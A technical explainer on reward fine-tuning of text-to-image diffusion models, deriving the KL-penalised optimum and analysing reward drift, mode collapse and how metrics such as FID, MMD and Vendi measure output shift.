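# Distribution shift and reward drift in fine-tuned text-to-image diffusion models

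## Fine-tuning, rewards and the shift they produce

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an image to match a written prompt. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of captioned pictures (pretraining), then often train it further for a narrower goal (fine-tuning), such as depicting one particular dog, putting the right number of objects in a scene, spelling the words on a sign, or making pictures that people like better. Fine-tuning is meant to change which images the model produces, but it rarely changes only what the developers intended. Different random seeds may start to produce nearly the same picture, and concepts unrelated to the fine-tuning may look different. When training maximises a score, the score can keep rising while the pictures get worse.

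To separate the wanted part of the change from the rest, we need some idea of what a perfectly executed fine-tuning run would do. If the model is trained against a score, with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, the ideal result is known exactly. It is a particular reweighting of the images that the pretrained model already makes.

### From noise to a distribution of images

To pretrain a diffusion model, developers add Gaussian noise to real images until nothing recognisable is left, and train a network to reverse the process in small steps. A sampler, the procedure that runs the trained network, starts from pure noise and repeats the reverse step until an image remains. In most popular samplers, each step is a random draw from a Gaussian. The network computes the mean from the current noisy image, the prompt and the step number, and the variance follows a fixed schedule.

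Flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 take a straighter path. For a training image x₀ and a noise sample ε, the partly noised image at time t is

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

and the network learns the velocity along that line, ε − x₀, by least squares. To generate a picture, the sampler draws fresh noise at t = 1 and follows the learned velocity back to t = 0. In the basic version no further randomness enters on the way, so the seed alone settles the picture for a given prompt.

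In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) write diffusion and flow models as one stochastic differential equation in which the amount of noise added during sampling can be chosen freely. A compensating term ensures that, at each moment, the distribution of partly denoised images is the same whatever amount is chosen. Fine-tuning methods that need randomness during sampling therefore also work on flow models.

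Given the prompt "a red bicycle against a wall" and a thousand different seeds, a text-to-image model generates a thousand images, some of a common kind and some of a rare one. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes this formally as a probability distribution p(x | c) over images x for each prompt c, which the model defines together with a fixed sampler. Changing the number of sampling steps can change this distribution even when the weights stay the same, so a fair comparison of two models uses the same sampler settings for both. Drawing images from p(x | c) is easy, but computing the probability of one finished image is intractable, and fine-tuning methods differ largely in how they work around this.

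### Five families of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward and continues training with the pretraining loss on new images, sometimes only a handful. The developer adds noise to each image, runs the network on it and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The loss covers only these images and their captions, so unless the developer adds something to it, it does not preserve the model's behaviour on other prompts. That behaviour can change as a side effect because all prompts share the same weights.

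Policy-gradient training borrows from reinforcement learning, where the standard recipe is to make outputs with a high reward more probable. Since the probability of a finished image is out of reach, Black and colleagues treat denoising as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image; the action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next; the reward r arrives once, at the end. Each step is a Gaussian draw, so its probability is exact. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), follows the gradient

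∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x₀, c) ]

which raises the probability of every step on the way to a high-scoring image. To take several updates from one batch of images, they weight each step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clip that ratio so that no update is large. The reward can be any procedure that returns a number. An alternative, reward-weighted regression, retrains the model on its own images with larger weights on the better ones. Black and colleagues consider it a very rough approximation, because the diffusion loss is only a bound on the true log-probability. The idea has since come back in refined form: Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, cite methods built on such a bound that reportedly train up to about 50 times faster than methods that work step by step.

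When the reward is itself a differentiable network, developers can fine-tune the model without reinforcement learning by passing the gradient of the score back through the sampler to the model's weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced this method as DRaFT. *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) groups it with two similar methods, ReFL and AlignProp, and notes that it is computationally demanding because the gradient has to pass back through the sampling steps, of which there are typically more than 20. Practitioners often pass the gradient through only some of the steps. *DiT-Air* (2025), a study of efficient model architectures, uses half of its 50. Training is fast because the gradient shows directly which pixel changes would raise the score, but for the same reason it also quickly finds changes that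 raise the score without improving anything else.

Preference optimisation starts from pairs of images for the same prompt, one better and one worse. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known version, the loss for a pair is

−log σ( β·[ log p(x⁺)/p₀(x⁺) − log p(x⁻)/p₀(x⁻) ] )

where x⁺ is the preferred image, x⁻ the rejected one, p₀ the frozen pretrained model, β a constant and σ the logistic function. The loss falls as the fine-tuned model raises the preferred image, relative to the pretrained model, by more than the rejected one. For diffusion models the intractable log-probabilities give way to differences in denoising error. The pairs need not come from people. *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (2026), which uses pairs with a different update rule, generates 24 candidates per prompt and draws 12 pairs in the order that a reward model gives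 them.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) came to image generation from language models. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers in the line of work that began in mid-2025 with Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*. For each prompt the model generates a group of G images, and the advantage of image i is its reward compared with its siblings:

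Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Four images with scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, so their advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each image's denoising steps in proportion to its advantage, with the same clipping as above. Comparing images within the group removes the need for the separate network that older methods train to estimate the expected reward, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies trivial differences when the scores are nearly equal. A deterministic flow sampler has no step probabilities to adjust, so Flow-GRPO switches to the equivalent noisy sampler during training. To save time, it also uses only 10 denoising steps in training, compared with 40 in normal use.

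### Kinds of reward

A reward model is a program that takes an image, and usually the prompt, and returns a number. Five kinds account for most published fine-tuning work on text-to-image models.

| Kind | Examples | Input | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | LAION aesthetics predictor | Image only | A linear model fitted to 176,000 human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 |
| Human preference | PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3, ImageReward | Image and prompt | Networks trained on people's judgements of generated images |
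| Text alignment | CLIPScore; a vision-language model with BERTScore | Image and prompt | Similarity between the prompt and the image, or between the prompt and a machine-written description of the image |
| Object detector | GenEval | Image and required objects | Detected objects, colours and positions; for counting, 1 minus the relative error in the count |
| Text recognition (OCR) | Spelling reward in Flow-GRPO | Image and target text | 1 minus the number of wrong characters divided by the length of the text, and never below 0 |

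*TextCraftor* (2024), which fine-tunes the text encoder, separates rewards that depend only on the image from rewards that also depend on the text. An aesthetic score depends only on the image, so a model can stop depicting what the prompt asked for without lowering its score. The LAION aesthetic predictor also has a known bias toward artwork, which Black and colleagues report made up most of its highest-rated training images.

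*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes model-based rewards from rule-based ones. A model-based reward such as ImageReward is trained on a finite set of human judgements and is reliable only for images like the ones judged. A rule-based reward such as text recognition can be perfectly accurate about the letters but measures nothing else in the picture. Both are therefore proxies for what people want. Some rewards are exceptions. Black and colleagues also trained models to make images that compress to small files, using file size as the reward, so the score and the goal were the same.

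### Shift and drift

Output shift is the change in the distribution of generated images, from the pretrained model's p₀(x | c) to the fine-tuned model's p(x | c). Reward shift is the corresponding change in the distribution of scores, which can be seen by scoring many images from each model and comparing the two histograms. Both terms are neutral, since successful fine-tuning produces both shifts. Drift is the part of a shift that the fine-tuning was not meant to cause.

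Fine-tuning maximises a score called the training reward, or proxy reward. Reward drift is a rise in this score without a matching rise in held-out rewards (scores computed as a check but never optimised) or human approval. Reward hacking, or over-optimisation, is a stronger condition. He et al., following earlier work, call a proxy hackable if a model that maximises it can end up worse on the true reward than the pretrained model. For example, a run shows reward drift if its aesthetic score rises by three points while human approval barely improves, and reward hacking if approval falls below its starting level.

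Papers use "drift" and "distribution shift" in different senses, and "reward drift" is not an established term. Passaro and colleagues use "drift" for any distance from the pretrained model's images, including the distance needed to raise the reward. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues use the word as it is used in stochastic differential equations, where the drift is the non-random term. The "drift field" in *Drifting Preference Optimization* is a direction of movement towards good samples and away from bad ones. He and colleagues reserve "distribution shift" for generated images that leave the region where the reward model is reliable. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses "reward collapse" to cover lost diversity, departure from the training data and exploitation of a faulty reward.

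### The optimum under a KL penalty

Many methods subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖p₀) = E[ log p(x | c)/p₀(x | c) ], averaged over images x from p

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For a fixed prompt, training then seeks the distribution p that maximises

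E[r(x, c)] − β·KL(p‖p₀)

where β > 0 sets the weight of the penalty. The solution takes a few lines. Write r as β·log exp(r/β) and gather everything under one logarithm. The objective becomes

−β·E[ log p(x | c) / ( p₀(x | c)·exp(r(x, c)/β) ) ]

The product in the denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its total, Z = E₀[exp(r/β)], where E₀ is the average over the pretrained model's images, makes it one:

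q(x | c) = p₀(x | c)·exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z

The objective is then −β·KL(p‖q) + β·log Z. Only the KL term depends on p, and it is minimised, at zero, when p = q. The optimum is therefore the pretrained density multiplied by exp(reward/β) and renormalised, which statisticians call an exponential tilt. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) states this result under the single condition that Z is finite.

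For two images of the same prompt the formula gives

q(x¹)/q(x²) = p₀(x¹)/p₀(x²) · exp( (r(x¹) − r(x²))/β )

With β = 0.1, if one image's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, fine-tuning multiplies its frequency relative to the other by e⁵, about 148. Images with equal rewards keep the same relative frequencies they had before fine-tuning.

At the optimum, fine-tuning changes the height of the reward histogram at score s from f₀(s), its value for the pretrained model, to f₀(s)·exp(s/β)/Z. The scaling factor depends only on the score, so the mixture of images within each bar stays the same, and all of the ideal output shift shows up in the reward shift. For a real model, the KL divergence is the sum of the divergence between the two histograms and the average divergence between the two models' distributions over images with the same score. The second part is zero at the optimum, so any amount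 of it in a real model is a shift that did not raise the reward. This part is large when a model's high-scoring images have all become alike.

Theory also gives an exact relation between reward and distance. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that the gain in average reward at the optimum equals β·[KL(q‖p₀) + KL(p₀‖q)]. The paper is about language models, but the proof uses nothing specific to text.

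### Illustration: normally distributed rewards

Suppose the pretrained model's rewards s for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. Multiplying the bell curve exp(−(s − μ)²/2) by exp(s/β) and completing the square gives another bell curve of the same width, centred on μ + 1/β. The KL divergence between the two distributions is half the squared distance between their centres, or 1/(2β²).

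| β | Rise in mean reward | KL cost (nats) | Share of pretrained images above the new mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 1 in about 31,600 |

The figures agree with the identity from Monteiro Paes and colleagues. The divergence is the same in both directions here, so the gain is 0.5 × (2 + 2) = 2 in the upper row and 0.25 × (8 + 8) = 4 in the lower one. Doubling the gain therefore quadruples the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives a general ceiling for rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal curve's: the gain cannot exceed √(2σ²·KL), where σ measures the spread of the rewards. Both rows of the illustration reach this ceiling exactly.

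The right-hand column of the table shows that at β = 0.25, half of the fine-tuned model's images reach a score that the pretrained model reached only about once in 31,600 attempts. Such images are rare in the training data of a reward model fitted to ordinary images. The table also overstates how high scores can go, because a real score such as the 1-to-10 aesthetic rating has an upper limit, and the histogram bunches up near it.

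### Illustration: a pass/fail reward

Now take one prompt and a reward that is 1 if the image contains what the prompt asked for and 0 if it does not. The pretrained model passes with probability 0.63. The tilt multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β), and a pass rate of 0.95 requires odds about 11 times higher, which corresponds to β ≈ 0.41. The cost is

0.95·ln(0.95/0.63) + 0.05·ln(0.05/0.37) ≈ 0.29 nats

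Even a pass rate of 100% would require only ln(1/0.63) ≈ 0.46 nats. All passing images have the same reward, so they keep their relative frequencies and their variety.

These numbers are similar to a real result. Liu and colleagues raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about object counts, colours and positions. The illustration simplifies that case. GenEval averages scores over many prompts, and a hard prompt requires a larger shift than an easy one. Raising a prompt's pass rate from 0.05 to 0.95, for example, takes 2.65 nats. The training reward also gave partial credit for nearly correct images.

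Even so, practice is very different. Passaro and colleagues compared versions of the same model that had been trained with different methods to about 0.95 on GenEval. Diversity, measured as the average perceptual distance between images generated from the same prompt, had fallen from 0.302 to between 0.095 and 0.218, depending on the method. Diversity can fall somewhat even at the optimum, because failing images that looked different from the passing ones mostly disappear. But the remaining diversity differed more than twofold between methods with nearly the same score, so reaching that score did not require the larger losses.

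### Why real training misses the optimum

Part of the reason is that developers penalise the KL divergence between sampling paths, because they cannot compute it between distributions of finished images. In practice, they use the squared difference between the two models' velocities. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that this changes the distribution that training produces. The path penalty compares the models from the same starting noise, which keeps its Gaussian distribution throughout training. Training can therefore reweight the images reachable from one starting point, but it cannot make the starting points that lead to high-reward images more common. If the sampler adds no further noise, each starting point leads to a single image, so there is nothing to reweight.

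Their remedy is a "memoryless" schedule, which adds so much noise early in sampling that the final image does not depend on the starting noise. With that schedule, the path penalty does yield the exponential tilt. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) confirms the condition but notes that, near the initial noise, the schedule needs clipping and accuracy requires smaller steps. Uehara and colleagues instead solve the problem by also training the distribution of the starting noise.

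The choice of optimiser also affects how much reward a model gains for a given shift. Monteiro Paes and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence for language models on a safety task and a summarisation task. Generating N answers and keeping the best one came close to the theoretical limit, whereas GRPO and PPO, an older policy-gradient method, obtained clearly less reward at the same KL divergence. These results do not establish a similar gap for image models, but image models are now trained with the same kind of algorithm.

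### Without a penalty

As β shrinks towards zero, the tilted distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring image that the pretrained model can produce, and every seed yields that image. Uehara and colleagues point out that setting β to exactly zero is a different problem, because the pretrained density drops out of the objective. The best solution is then the highest-scoring arrangement of pixels, whether or not it resembles a natural image. A reward model fitted to natural images is unreliable on images that don't resemble them.

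With a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, any distribution over passing images attains the maximum reward, whether it keeps the full variety of the pretrained model or repeats a single image. Which distribution the model reaches depends on the training dynamics, which favour repetition. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards repetition to the objective of maximising expected reward, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes it. A toy model with one adjustable parameter per image shows how this can happen. The gradient for each parameter is the image's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If two passing images have probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, the parameter of the more probable one grows twice as fast. Its lead widens with every update, so a small difference in probability after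 pretraining can end with the model producing only one image.

### When the reward contains error

A learned reward is the true value plus some error, and the tilt multiplies the density by exp(error/β) just as it does by exp(true value/β). If the proxy ranks a worse image above a better one, the optimum overproduces the worse image by an exponential factor, which grows as β falls. Monteiro Paes and colleagues state more generally that the gain in true reward after optimising a proxy equals the covariance, over the pretrained model's images, between the true reward and the weight exp(proxy/β)/Z. As β falls, that weight concentrates on the few images with the highest proxy scores, so the gain increasingly depends on whether those images are really good. In principle, a developer can estimate the covariance before any training, from the pretrained model's images alone, but the estimate is practical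 only for mild tilts. In the normal illustration, 1,000 weighted images are as informative as about 18 unweighted ones at β = 0.5, and they provide almost no information at β = 0.25.

The harm from the error depends on how the error is distributed. If half of the proxy's variance in the earlier normal-distribution example comes from true value and half from independent error, then at β = 0.25 the proxy rises by 4 and the true value by 2. This gap is reward drift, and it widens as β falls, but people still get better images. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more generally that if the error is independent of the true value, both have light tails (extreme values are exponentially rare), and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

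The conclusion reverses when rewards have heavy tails. Suppose the pretrained model makes a certain flawed image once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it 1,000 points above average. Raising its frequency to 1% lifts the average reward by about 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, while 99% of the images stay the same. If rewards were normally distributed, the same divergence would lift the average by 0.4. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards have heavy tails, some models reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no KL divergence, and that the true value does not rise if it has light tails. With heavy-tailed rewards, Z is also infinite and the exponential tilt does not exist.

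Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two language reward models. The scores of 16,000 generated texts looked roughly normal, and the researchers searched for adversarial inputs but found none that easily raised the average reward. They warn that the favourable theorem requires error and true value to be independent, which is probably not the case in practice.

Most image rewards have a fixed maximum, which Kwa and colleagues note prevents the extreme case. Ordinary hacking can still occur. In *DiT-Air*, the training reward was HPSv2 on a scale from 0 to 1, with gradients passed back through the sampler. The reward model still gave very high scores to some poor images, so the developers stopped training early.

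## How the shift is measured

Researchers cannot compute the KL divergence between the distributions of finished images, so they measure output shift from samples. They generate images with the original and fine-tuned models, then calculate how far apart the two sets are, how varied each set is and how their reward scores differ.

These calculations rarely use raw pixels. An encoder, a neural network trained for another task, converts each image into a list of numbers called features. Images with similar content receive similar features. The most common encoders are Inception-v3, which learned to sort photographs into the categories of the ImageNet collection; DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images; and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions.

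### Fréchet distance

Let μ be the mean of the fine-tuned model's features and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Let μ₀ and Σ₀ be the same quantities for a set of reference images. The Fréchet distance (FD) is

FD = ‖μ − μ₀‖² + Tr( Σ + Σ₀ − 2·(ΣΣ₀)^½ )

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With Inception features this is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the standard score for image generators. For a single feature with standard deviations σ and σ₀ it reduces to

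FD = (μ − μ₀)² + (σ − σ₀)²

which rises when the average image changes and also when the spread does. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes FID as a convenient Gaussian stand-in for a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the features of one set would have to move, by the shortest plan, to become the other set. The two agree when the features are normally distributed. According to *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026), Inception features of standard datasets fail tests of normality.

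Since the formula contains only means and covariances, two very different sets can have a distance of zero. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from noise and optimised 512 small images until their Inception mean and covariance matched those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 held-out real photographs (lower is better). In *AdvFD* (2026), a learned pattern of visible noise lowered the FID of generated images from 3.31 to 2.56. Both results come from deliberate attacks on the metric, so they do not show that ordinary fine-tuning produces such images. However, a low FD is weak evidence of good images once training has optimised for it.

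FD alone also cannot distinguish diversity collapse from too much variety. In the one-feature formula, FD increases by 0.25 whether the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5 or rises from 1 to 1.5.

The result also depends on the encoder. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) summarises studies in which FID agreed poorly with human judgement, including one in which it underrated diffusion models of faces. Faces differ a good deal from the ImageNet photographs Inception was trained on. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), Yang, Geng and colleagues trained generators to minimise FD itself, and newer encoders gave better-looking images with a worse FID. Values from different encoders are not comparable. For the same Flow-GRPO checkpoint, Passaro and colleagues report an FD of 114 in Inception features and 1,019 in DINOv2 features, and the gap reflects the scale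 of the features rather than the size of the shift.

*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* notes that resizing identical images in different ways changes FID by several points. JPEG compression can change it too. A fair comparison therefore uses the same resizing method and file format for both models' images.

### Kernel distances

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two image sets pair by pair, without fitting a Gaussian. It needs a kernel k, a function that returns a high value for similar features and a low value for dissimilar ones:

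MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two images from one set, and y and y′ are two from the other. If the sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, so the terms cancel. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses Inception features with the cubic kernel (x·y/d + 1)³, where d is the number of features. CMMD uses CLIP features with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2h²), where the bandwidth h determines how close two images must be to count as similar.

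With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical. KID is weaker because it is also zero whenever the distributions share all moments up to the third. Their main practical advantage is that the usual estimates are unbiased. For two sets of images from the same model, the estimates average zero at any sample size, though a single estimate can be slightly negative. Passaro and colleagues also calculate an MMD without an encoder, directly on the compressed representation that Stable Diffusion denoises.

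An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to detect a real change. Chen tested whether the metrics could detect 100-dimensional features shrinking around an unchanged mean, the pattern that diversity collapse leaves. With 100 samples, KID detected the change less than a quarter of the time for shrinkages of 5% to 25%. FID detected a 5% shrinkage about three times in four, but only with 1,000 samples.

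### Which images to compare with

The reference set determines what a distance means. Suppose real photographs have an average of 0 on some feature, the pretrained model has an average of 2, and fine-tuning moves the average to −2, all with the same spread. The FD from photographs is 4 both before and after fine-tuning, but the FD between the pretrained and fine-tuned models' images is 16. If fine-tuning had moved the average to 0 instead, the FD from photographs would have fallen to 0, while the FD from the pretrained model's images would have risen to 4.

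The reference for measuring drift should be a set of the pretrained model's own images. Passaro and colleagues use this reference because it separates the change due to fine-tuning from the pretrained model's existing mismatch with real images. For realism, the reference should be real photographs, and the pretrained model should also be scored against them. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) finds that FID depends on the structure of the reference set, and that the dependence remains after replacing Inception with DINOv2 or the Fréchet distance with MMD.

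Even with real photographs as the reference, a lower FID does not necessarily mean more realistic images. Yang and colleagues measured the ImageNet validation photographs against the training photographs and obtained an FID of 1.68. Many recent generators have a lower FID, around 1.5 or below, but people can still easily tell their images from real photographs.

Distance from the pretrained model measures the whole output shift, including the changes the developers wanted. One way to isolate drift is to test the model on prompts whose outputs fine-tuning should not have changed. Passaro and colleagues evaluate each model on prompts from its training task and on DrawBench, a general prompt collection. Large changes on unrelated prompts are easier to attribute to drift, though a model that has learned to count better may rightly change some of those images too.

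### Pooling prompts hides collapse

Calculating a single distance between the two models' images, pooled across all prompts, can conceal almost all of a collapse. Suppose we measure one feature on images from two prompts, with half the images from each. For the pretrained model, the feature's values are centred at 0 for one prompt and 10 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 for each prompt. Fine-tuning keeps the same centres but reduces each standard deviation to 0.1, so the images for each prompt become nearly identical.

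For each prompt separately, the distance is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. In the pooled sets, the distance between the two prompts adds 25 to the variance, because every value lies about 5 away from the overall mean of 5. The pooled variance is 1 + 25 = 26 before fine-tuning and 0.01 + 25 = 25.01 after it. The standard deviations are 5.099 and 5.001, and the distance is

(5.099 − 5.001)² ≈ 0.01

The pooled value is about 80 times smaller. The covariance of a pooled set is the average covariance within prompts plus the covariance of the prompt averages. When the prompts describe very different things, the second term dominates, and it barely changes when each prompt's images become alike.

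Passaro and colleagues avoid this by computing the FD for each prompt and averaging the results. They use 256 prompts from each collection and 64 images per prompt, for a total of 16,384 images per model and collection. Pooling these images across prompts would make the estimate much more stable, but it would measure something less useful.

### Sample size and the same-model baseline

FD is hard to estimate reliably for each prompt. A covariance matrix for Inception's 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and Yang and colleagues note that a reliable estimate needs far more than 2,048 images. A set of 64 images can vary in at most 63 directions, and a second set from the same model varies in a different 63 directions, so the formula gives a large distance even though both sets come from the same distribution.

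The bias remains sizeable with much larger sets. Chen compared real photographs with others from the same collection, so the true distance was zero. The FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000. This is why researchers usually generate 10,000 or 50,000 images for an FID, which *MIND* (2026) criticises for the computation it requires. An older correction, FID∞, calculates the score at several sample sizes and extrapolates to an infinite one. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) studies how many samples an accurate estimate requires.

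At 64 images per prompt, the bias can reverse the ranking of two models. In an artificial example, each set has 64 images, and each image has 2,048 independent features that are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in the pretrained model. The estimates below follow from random-matrix theory.

| Fine-tuned model | True FD | Typical estimate from 64 images per set |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the pretrained model | 0 | About 3,550 |
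| Same means, every standard deviation halved | 512 | About 2,300 |

The collapsed model appears closer to the pretrained model than a second set of images from the pretrained model does. With so few images, the two sets being compared vary in mostly different directions, so the cross term in the formula is small and the estimate is mostly the sum of the two variances. The collapsed model's images vary less, which makes the estimated distance smaller.

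Real features are strongly correlated and vary mainly along far fewer directions, so the effect should be milder in practice. It does not appear to have dominated in the results of Passaro and colleagues. The least diverse of their models trained on GenEval also had the largest FD from the pretrained model, presumably because its average features had moved a long way. Still, the example is a reason to report a diversity measure with every per-prompt FD.

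Passaro and colleagues state that their per-prompt values are far larger than ordinary FDs and are meaningful only relative to one another. Comparing them requires the same encoder, prompts, number of images and sampler settings. The comparison can show which of two models is further from the pretrained model, but not how much of either distance reflects a real shift.

A same-model baseline shows how much of the measured distance could come from sampling alone. The researcher generates two sets of images with the pretrained model, using the same prompts but different seeds, and measures the distance between them. If a fine-tuned model's distance is 114, a baseline of 100 would leave a small excess, while a baseline of 20 would mean that most of the distance reflects a shift. Repeating the calculation with several pairs of sets shows how much the baseline fluctuates. Passaro and colleagues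 calculate such a baseline from two halves of a reference sample and use it to scale a penalty during training. Their published comparison has no baseline row for the 64-image evaluation.

In that evaluation, every model starts from the same 64 noise samples for a given prompt, so an unchanged model would reproduce the reference images exactly and get a distance of zero instead of the baseline value. For a fine-tuned model's distance to be comparable with the baseline, its images and the reference images should come from different seeds, as they do in the baseline.

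### Proposed replacements for FID

Yang and colleagues apply the idea of a baseline to realism. They divide the distance between generated images and ImageNet training photographs by the distance between validation and training photographs, which makes the ratio 1 for real images:

FDr = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training)

Their FDr⁶ score averages this ratio over six encoders. Training on FD in Inception features lowered one generator's FID to 0.72, well below the 1.68 of real photographs, but the FDr⁶ they report after training on FD is 1.89, nearly twice the value for real images. Drift could likewise be divided by the same-model baseline.

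Other proposals concern the distance itself. *MIND* projects the features onto many lines and compares the distributions along each line. This takes fewer images than FD and makes it harder for a model to score well by matching only means and covariances. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* splits the usual FD into a sum of contributions from separate directions in feature space. For a fine-tuned model, these contributions could indicate which aspects of the images had shifted.

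Chen proposes a diagnostic called ZID, which is the closest fit to the problem of diversity collapse because it has a sign. It measures how similar the images are within each set, then repeats the calculation many times with the labels "reference" and "generated" shuffled at random. With B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a score at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

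For the optimised noise images, none of 499 shuffles gave a score that large, so p = 0.002, while the held-out photographs had p = 0.328. ZID labels generated images under-dispersed if they are more alike than shuffling would explain. In tests, it gave this label to two ImageNet generators at high guidance, a setting that strengthens the influence of the requested class and reduces variety. Chen did not test reward-fine-tuned models. A small p-value shows only that a difference exists, and with enough images even a trivial shift becomes detectable.

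### Same prompt, same seed

When two models start from the same prompt and noise, their images can be compared one by one. Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Assessing Open-World Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization* to look for side effects of customisation, which teaches a model one new object or person from a few pictures. They customised ten models, each with five images of a different concept, and ran them on 10,000 user-written prompts, most of them unrelated to the new concepts. For each prompt, they calculated the cosine similarity between the CLIP features of the customised and original models' images.

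An unaltered model would score 1 on every pair. There is no sampling noise to subtract, so the method can detect small changes from few images, including changes that affect a single prompt. It also identifies which pairs changed most. Laria and colleagues plotted the distribution of similarities and inspected pairs from both ends, which ranged from images that differed only in colour or detail to images with entirely different content. CLIP similarity is less useful for describing the change, so they added colour measurements and zero-shot classification.

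The average squared feature distance between images paired by seed cannot be smaller than the FD between the two sets. This is because pairing by seed is only one way to match the two sets of features, while the Wasserstein distance uses the matching with the smallest average squared distance. A small paired distance therefore rules out a large shift in those features.

A large distance between images generated from the same noise does not imply a large FD. Suppose the pretrained model turns noise z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, into an image with feature value z, and the fine-tuned model turns the same noise into −z. Both models produce the same distribution, so the FD is zero, but the average squared distance between pairs is 4. Fine-tuning has changed only which seed produces which image. This matters to a user who relies on a saved seed, but it is not an output shift.

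A second useful baseline is the similarity between images that the pretrained model generates from different seeds for the same prompt. Once the similarity between the pretrained and fine-tuned models' images for the same prompt and seed falls to this level, sharing a seed no longer makes the images more alike. If the sampler adds noise during generation, both models must also receive the same noise at every step.

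The result again depends on the choice of distance. CLIP features mostly reflect content. LPIPS, a perceptual distance, compares a network's responses at corresponding positions in the two images, so moving an object to the other side of the picture can raise the distance sharply. DreamSim, trained on human judgements of similarity, is meant to match those judgements more closely.

### Diversity

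The most direct measure of variety is the average distance between pairs of images generated from the same prompt. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, calculate it with both LPIPS and DreamSim. If z is an image's DreamSim feature vector, scaled to length 1, the DreamSim version is

Div = E[1 − z·z′] = 1 − ‖E[z]‖²

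The second form follows because the two images are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. This form also equals the total variance of the scaled features. When all images are identical, the average vector has length 1 and the diversity is zero.

The average distance between pairs is a poor measure of how many distinct images a set contains. If 64 images all differ from each other by a distance of 0.3, the average is 0.3. A collapsed set of only two images, 0.6 apart and repeated 32 times each, also averages about 0.3, because slightly more than half of its pairs have a distance of 0.6 and the rest have a distance of zero.

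The Vendi score separates these two cases. It begins with a table of the similarities between all n images, divides every entry by n and finds the eigenvalues λᵢ, which add up to 1. The score is

Vendi = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ·ln λᵢ )

The score estimates the effective number of distinct images. It runs from 1, when all images are identical, to n, the number of images, when no image resembles another. With similarity defined as 1 minus distance, the 64 varied images score about 6.2 and the two repeated ones about 1.8. Like FD, the score depends on the number of images and on the encoder, so only values from the same set-up are comparable.

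Both measures apply to one set at a time and don't show where its images lie in feature space, so a model could raise them by adding distorted or off-topic images. Precision and recall instead compare the generated set with a reference set. For precision, a sphere around each reference image extends to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set, and precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere. Recall is the share of reference images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated images.

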